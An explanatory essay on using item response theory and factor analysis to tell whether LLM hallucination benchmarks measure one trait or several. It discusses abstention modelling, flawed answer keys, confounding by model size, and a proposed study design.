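Two models can have the same hallucination rate and fail different questions. If a weak model keeps getting hard questions right and a strong one keeps missing easy ones, they probably differ in more than one trait, but their total scores won't show it. Researchers use item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, to estimate hidden traits from the individual answers and to check how many traits are needed to explain those answers.

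### A curve for every question

The two-parameter model gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination, a, describes how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Ability has no natural zero or unit, so researchers usually set its average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

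If a question has b = 1 and a = 2, then a(θ − b) is 2 for a language model with θ = 2. Since exp(−2) is about 0.135, the model has a 1/1.135, or 88%, probability of answering correctly. The table adds two other models and an equally difficult question that discriminates less.

| Ability θ | Question with a = 2 | Question with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

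A computer program estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by looking for the values that make the observed answers most likely. Because it also estimates difficulty, it can compare language models that answered different questions.

A test is one-dimensional if a single θ for each language model explains the correlations between answers to different questions. Correct answers to two questions will usually correlate across models, because the more able models get both right. But among models with the same θ, success on one question should not predict success on the other. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this condition can fail even if a model has no memory of earlier questions. If two questions are about Polish football, models trained on more Polish text may get both right whatever their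 general ability, and the answers will correlate more than θ predicts. Many correlations that θ doesn't explain suggest that the test also measures another trait.

Researchers can also fit one trait and then several to the same answers. Adding a trait never makes the best fit worse, so a fair comparison has to penalise complexity. A common measure is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = d ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

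Here d is the number of estimated quantities, n is the number of test-takers, and L is the probability of the observed answers under the best fit. A lower BIC is better. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses item response theory to test whether a single ability lies behind all planning tasks, and reports evidence for two abilities.

### Eight subjects, one main ability

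Humanity's Last Exam sorts its questions into eight subject areas, and readers often treat the subject scores as measures of separate abilities. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested whether they are in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, using 29 models and 428 questions. They had excluded another 85 questions that every model got wrong, since these can't distinguish between the models.

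The subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers. To test whether this was more than chance, Sharma and colleagues simulated 29 models that differed in only one ability. In the simulations, the labels explained 3.1% on average and more than 4.2% only one time in twenty, so the 3.5% is no evidence of separate abilities. After they controlled for general ability, questions on the same subject also did not correlate noticeably more than questions on different subjects.

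Another of their four checks, however, gave evidence against a single ability. With a single ability, the typical rank correlation between accuracies in two subjects should have been about 0.68, but it was 0.43. Only 0.6% of the simulated datasets gave a value that low, which is still significant after correction for four checks. Sharma and colleagues conclude that one general reasoning ability dominates, although rankings shift somewhat between subjects. If subject abilities correlated at 0.8, their most sensitive check would have detected that they were separate about 79% of the time, but if they correlated at 0.9, it would have done so only about a third of the time.

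Some subjects in Humanity's Last Exam had fewer than 30 questions, and these simulations show that the noise from such short tests is enough to pull the expected correlation well below 1 even if there is only one ability. The closed-book and search parts of FACTS each have more than 1,800 questions, so this kind of noise explains little of the low correlation between them (0.23).

The study can't show whether hallucination is a separate trait, because it scored answers only as right or wrong and its checks relied on subject labels. A tendency to guess would affect answers in all eight subjects, so these checks could easily miss it.

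### When the answer key is the problem

Faulty answer keys can also produce leftover correlations. If a key still lists former office-holders, models with newer training data will be marked wrong on all the outdated questions, and this fault in the test may appear in the analysis as an extra trait.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for faulty questions using 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better reply to a request, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. Their curve adds a floor c, which allows for lucky guesses, and a ceiling d:

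P(matches the key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On a sound question, a very strong model should nearly always match the reference answer, so d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each question once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged it if d = 0 fitted better. The d = 0 fit is better when stronger models are more likely to reject the reference answer.

Of the 874 questions they flagged, about 81% had a wrong reference answer or no single best one, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled. For example, the reference answer to a question on Japanese business etiquette was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

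These success rates may be somewhat too high. The method flags questions on which strong models disagree with the answer key, and GPT-5.4 labelled questions as faulty by combining the judgements of several strong models. If strong models share a mistake, the method and the check will both be wrong in the same way.

That matters especially for hallucination benchmarks, because some of their questions test for false beliefs that many models share. If stronger models have learned a popular misconception more thoroughly, they will fail such a question more often than weaker ones, and the method will flag the question even though the answer key is right. A person should therefore check flagged questions before deleting them.

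Wrong answer keys can also make a model look better than it is. Skywork-Reward V2, a small model built to score other models' replies, agreed with 78% of the wrong reference answers that Land and Bikel detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

### Why abstention needs its own step

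An abstention is neither right nor wrong, so the basic curve can't represent it. If testers count abstentions as wrong, θ mixes knowledge with willingness to answer. If they count everything except a false answer as a success, a model that never answers gets the highest θ. If they leave abstentions out, they assume that declining is unrelated to whether the model would have been right. De Boeck and Partchev (2012) point out in *IRTrees* that counting skipped questions as wrong and treating them as missing at random both rest on untested assumptions.

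A single logistic curve may have the wrong shape for false answers. Fan and colleagues found that models tend to decline questions about invented works and make up answers about obscure real ones. Models usually answer correctly about famous works. False answers would therefore become more common and then rarer as a subject becomes more familiar, but a logistic curve can only rise or only fall.

De Boeck and Partchev split each response into two steps. The test-taker decides whether to answer, and any answer is then right or wrong. Each step has its own trait:

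P(answers) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ + β₁)))

P(right, if answered) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₂ + β₂)))

The tendency to answer is θ₁, which plays much the same role as the criterion in signal detection theory, and ability is θ₂. Each question has a β₁, which is higher if the question is more likely to get an answer, and a β₂, which is higher if the question is easy. The formulas have no discrimination parameter because the software that De Boeck and Partchev used can't estimate one.

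The chance of a correct answer is P(answers) × P(right, if answered), and the chance of a false one is P(answers) × (1 − P(right, if answered)). To fit the model, a researcher records each response as a pair of entries: (0, missing) for a skipped question, (1, 0) for a wrong answer, and (1, 1) for a right one. The fit also estimates how strongly θ₁ and θ₂ correlate across test-takers.

As an illustration, take two made-up language models that are each right half the time when they answer:

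| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 90% | 40% |
| Right, share of attempted questions | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 45% | 20% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 45% | 20% |
| Wrong, share of non-correct responses | 82% | 25% |

X looks much better on accuracy, and Y looks much better on the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis uses. If β₁ and β₂ are 0 for every question, both models have θ₂ = 0 and differ only in θ₁, which is 2.2 for X and −0.4 for Y.

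If a model attempts a share r of the questions and answers a share p of those correctly, its hallucination rate over non-correct responses is r(1 − p)/(1 − rp). If X improved to answer 80% of its attempted questions correctly, its rate would fall only to 64%, still far above Y's. The rate therefore depends on both traits, but in this example the tendency to answer has the larger effect.

Real models don't decline questions at random. If Y mostly declines questions it would have got wrong, its 50% comes from questions it was more likely to get right, and it has less knowledge than X. The analysis therefore has to let the two traits correlate, since assuming they are unrelated could hide this difference.

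A correlation between the two traits can show that more knowledgeable models answer more often, but not that a particular model declines exactly the questions it can't answer. To treat θ₂ as general knowledge, a researcher has to assume that, among models with the same values of both traits, declining a question is unrelated to whether the model would have got it right. A tester can check this assumption by also telling the model to guess. In the open-rubric experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered some of the questions it had declined when it was told to guess.

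### Skipped questions in exams

Studies of people show how to test these assumptions. In *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses*, Bacci and Bartolucci (2014) analysed a 2011 entrance test for an Italian economics faculty. The test had 36 multiple-choice questions and penalised a wrong answer more heavily than a blank. On average, applicants skipped 9% of questions on verbal comprehension, 15% on logic and 39% on mathematics.

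Bacci and Bartolucci built on a 1983 suggestion by the psychometrician Frederic Lord that a person's answers depend on temperament as well as ability. They compared three explanations of skipping:

| Whether an applicant answers depends on | BIC |
|---|---|
| ability and a separate tendency to answer | 67,369 |
| only the separate tendency | 67,677 |
| only ability | 69,080 |

The explanation with both influences fits the data best, and leaving out the separate tendency worsens the fit far more than leaving out ability. The tendency had a significant effect on 32 of the 36 questions, while ability had one on 14, ten of them in mathematics. When Bacci and Bartolucci instead treated the skipped questions as missing at random, the estimated share of applicants in the highest ability group fell from 28% to 19%.

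Similar results come from other settings. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) examined experts who may answer "inconclusive" and found that a two-step tree model fitted the data better than the alternatives. In *A Problem that Shouldn’t be Skipped*, Johansson, Savi and Hofman (2024) studied an online platform for practising arithmetic and language and found that skipping questions makes one-trait estimates of ability less accurate.

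*An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (2019) also separates questions that a person skips from those the person never reaches. Testers of language models need a similar distinction. In Sharma and colleagues' first round of data, 8.2% of responses contained no usable answer, mostly because of empty outputs and technical failures. Counting a failed connection as an abstention would give the model the wrong θ₁, because the failure is not evidence of caution.

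### Factor analysis and model size

Factor analysis looks for hidden traits in test scores rather than in single answers. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few factors plus an error specific to that test. The weights are called loadings. If two tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor and share nothing else, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Researchers estimate the loadings from the observed correlations.

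Item response and factor models often yield one very large factor when fitted to language models' scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 language models on ten standard benchmarks. This factor could be a general ability, but differences in model size could produce much the same pattern.

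In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns studied the effect of model size using 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems on subjects such as sarcasm, dates and logical deduction. Every model had to choose an option, so none could abstain. Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. The models' scores on this factor were moderately related to their number of parameters (R² = 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect relationship).

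Kearns then treated size as an influence on the abilities and replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, since a score can't rise above 100%. With both changes, three sizeable factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the general factor was largely a stand-in for size.

The published results don't fully support this explanation. Changing the curve without adding size gives almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the new curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size improved the BIC but made several other measures of fit slightly worse. All three new factors are still related to size.

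A simpler calculation in the same work is better evidence that model size matters. The average rank correlation between scores on the 19 tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between the tasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

Correlations between hallucination benchmarks need the same check. Suppose that, across a group of models, two error rates correlate at 0.6 and each correlates at −0.7 with size. The correlation between them with size held constant is

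(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.11 / 0.51 ≈ 0.22.

Most of the apparent agreement would then come from size. The positive correlations in PRISM may have this problem. Knowledge can have the same effect, and Qiu and colleagues suspect it does in their results. Developers rarely publish the size of commercial models, but the score on a separate knowledge test could replace size in the calculation.

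Holding size constant also removes part of what the researcher wants to measure if larger models really are less prone to hallucinate. Size is a less likely explanation for the agreement in how often models decline to answer on FACTS, since Artificial Analysis found that larger models don't consistently have lower hallucination rates on its own test.

### The closest study so far

No published study appears to have fitted several hallucination benchmarks jointly with a separate trait for abstention, and none appears to have applied item response analysis to SimpleQA. In the closest work, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed TruthfulQA together with seven tests of how models handle harmful requests or harmless ones that look suspicious. They collected answers from 192 models and used 134 of the models to estimate the number of traits.

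A single factor explained 47% of the variation in the abilities and fitted badly, with an RMSEA (a standard measure of misfit) of 0.32, where researchers usually want at most 0.10. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77% and fitted acceptably on another common measure, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three. They call them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with how strictly a model refused dangerous requests (0.01). The strictness tests also show how an average can mislead, since a model could raise its score on most of them by refusing indiscriminately. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8.

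This is good evidence against a single "safety" trait, but it is only indirectly relevant to hallucination, because refusing to explain how to make a weapon is different from admitting ignorance of a birthday. The truthfulness factor also rests on just two tests, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their names for the factors are only summaries and that the data don't clearly favor either two factors or three.

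The separation has a practical benefit. A test of 25 questions chosen for the truthfulness factor ranked models much as the full TruthfulQA does, with a correlation of 0.73. When the researchers spread the same number of questions over all eight benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.60.

### Few models, many relatives

Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, but studies of language models tend to have far more questions than models, which makes estimates for individual questions unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and fitted each half separately. On one benchmark, the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that make extreme values less likely raised the figure to 68%.

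The number of models also overstates the amount of independent information. Of the 192 models in that study, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Kearns describes an earlier analysis of the same leaderboard that cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones, but the new study keeps nearly all the models. Land and Bikel were stricter, avoiding any pair of models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. The planning study counts each combination of a model and a test condition as a separate test-taker, which adds data but not independent models.

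Ability estimates from different groups of models may not be comparable either. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists conditions for comparing them, including that the questions work the same way for each group. A question about the governor elected in 2022 is easy for a model with recent training data and almost impossible for one with older data, even if both have the same general ability. Giving the question a single difficulty for all models would then distort both ability estimates.

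Researchers can only find traits that their questions bring out. SimpleQA excludes facts that change, so no analysis of it could find a tendency to give outdated answers. Five of the eight benchmarks in the safety study test refusals of harmful requests, so it is unsurprising that two of the study's three factors mostly concern refusal. The difficulty parameters account for differences between questions, which Tang and colleagues found can be large, but they can't make up for kinds of question the test leaves out.

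### What would decide between one trait and several

A decisive study would need at least a hundred models from many developers, with few near-copies. Each model would answer several hundred questions of each kind: lasting facts, facts that have changed, real and invented names, and questions about supplied documents. Testers would ask every question twice with the model free to decline and once with an instruction to guess. Asking twice would help separate stable differences from chance, and the forced guess would show what the model might have answered when it declined. People would need to check a sample of the grades for each kind of question.

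For each question, the chance that a language model answers could then follow

P(answers) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gK + R − h))),

where K is the model's ability on that kind of question, g is the effect of ability on answering, R is its readiness to answer, and h is higher for questions that discourage answers. Another curve would describe whether an answer is right. Researchers could compare three versions:

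| Version | Readiness to answer, R |
|---|---|
| Ability only | the same for all language models |
| One general readiness | one value for each language model |
| Several kinds of readiness | a separate value for each language model on each kind of question |

All three versions should allow a separate ability for each kind of question. Otherwise, a model that reads documents badly could appear unusually ready to answer questions about them.

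If the version with one general readiness had the lowest BIC, that would support the view that hallucination is one tendency to answer without knowing. A tougher test would use language models left out of the fit. Researchers would estimate a new model's readiness from its answers about lasting facts, then predict how often it declines questions about documents or invented names. If one general readiness predicted this about as well as separate values for each kind of question, a single readiness score would be enough for most purposes. If the predictions failed, benchmarks would have to report each kind separately.

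The correlations between the kinds matter more in practice than a low BIC for the version with several kinds, because with enough data even a trivial difference improves the fit. If the correlations were 0.95, a single readiness score would lose very little information, but at 0.3 it would hide most of the differences between models. Before collecting data, the researchers should run simulations like those of Sharma and colleagues to find out how many models they need to tell these cases apart.

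Hallucination involves more than readiness to answer, so the analysis would also need to distinguish kinds of wrong answers. On questions about changed facts, for example, it could separate names that were once correct from names that never were, as Elbadry and colleagues did. Scoring responses only as right, wrong or abstained would hide this difference.

Much of the closed-book data may already exist. Artificial Analysis has run its test on hundreds of model configurations, and it could publish the label for each model's answer to each question without revealing the questions. Researchers could then fit the two-step model to these labels, but they would still have to collect matching results on documents, changed facts and invented names.
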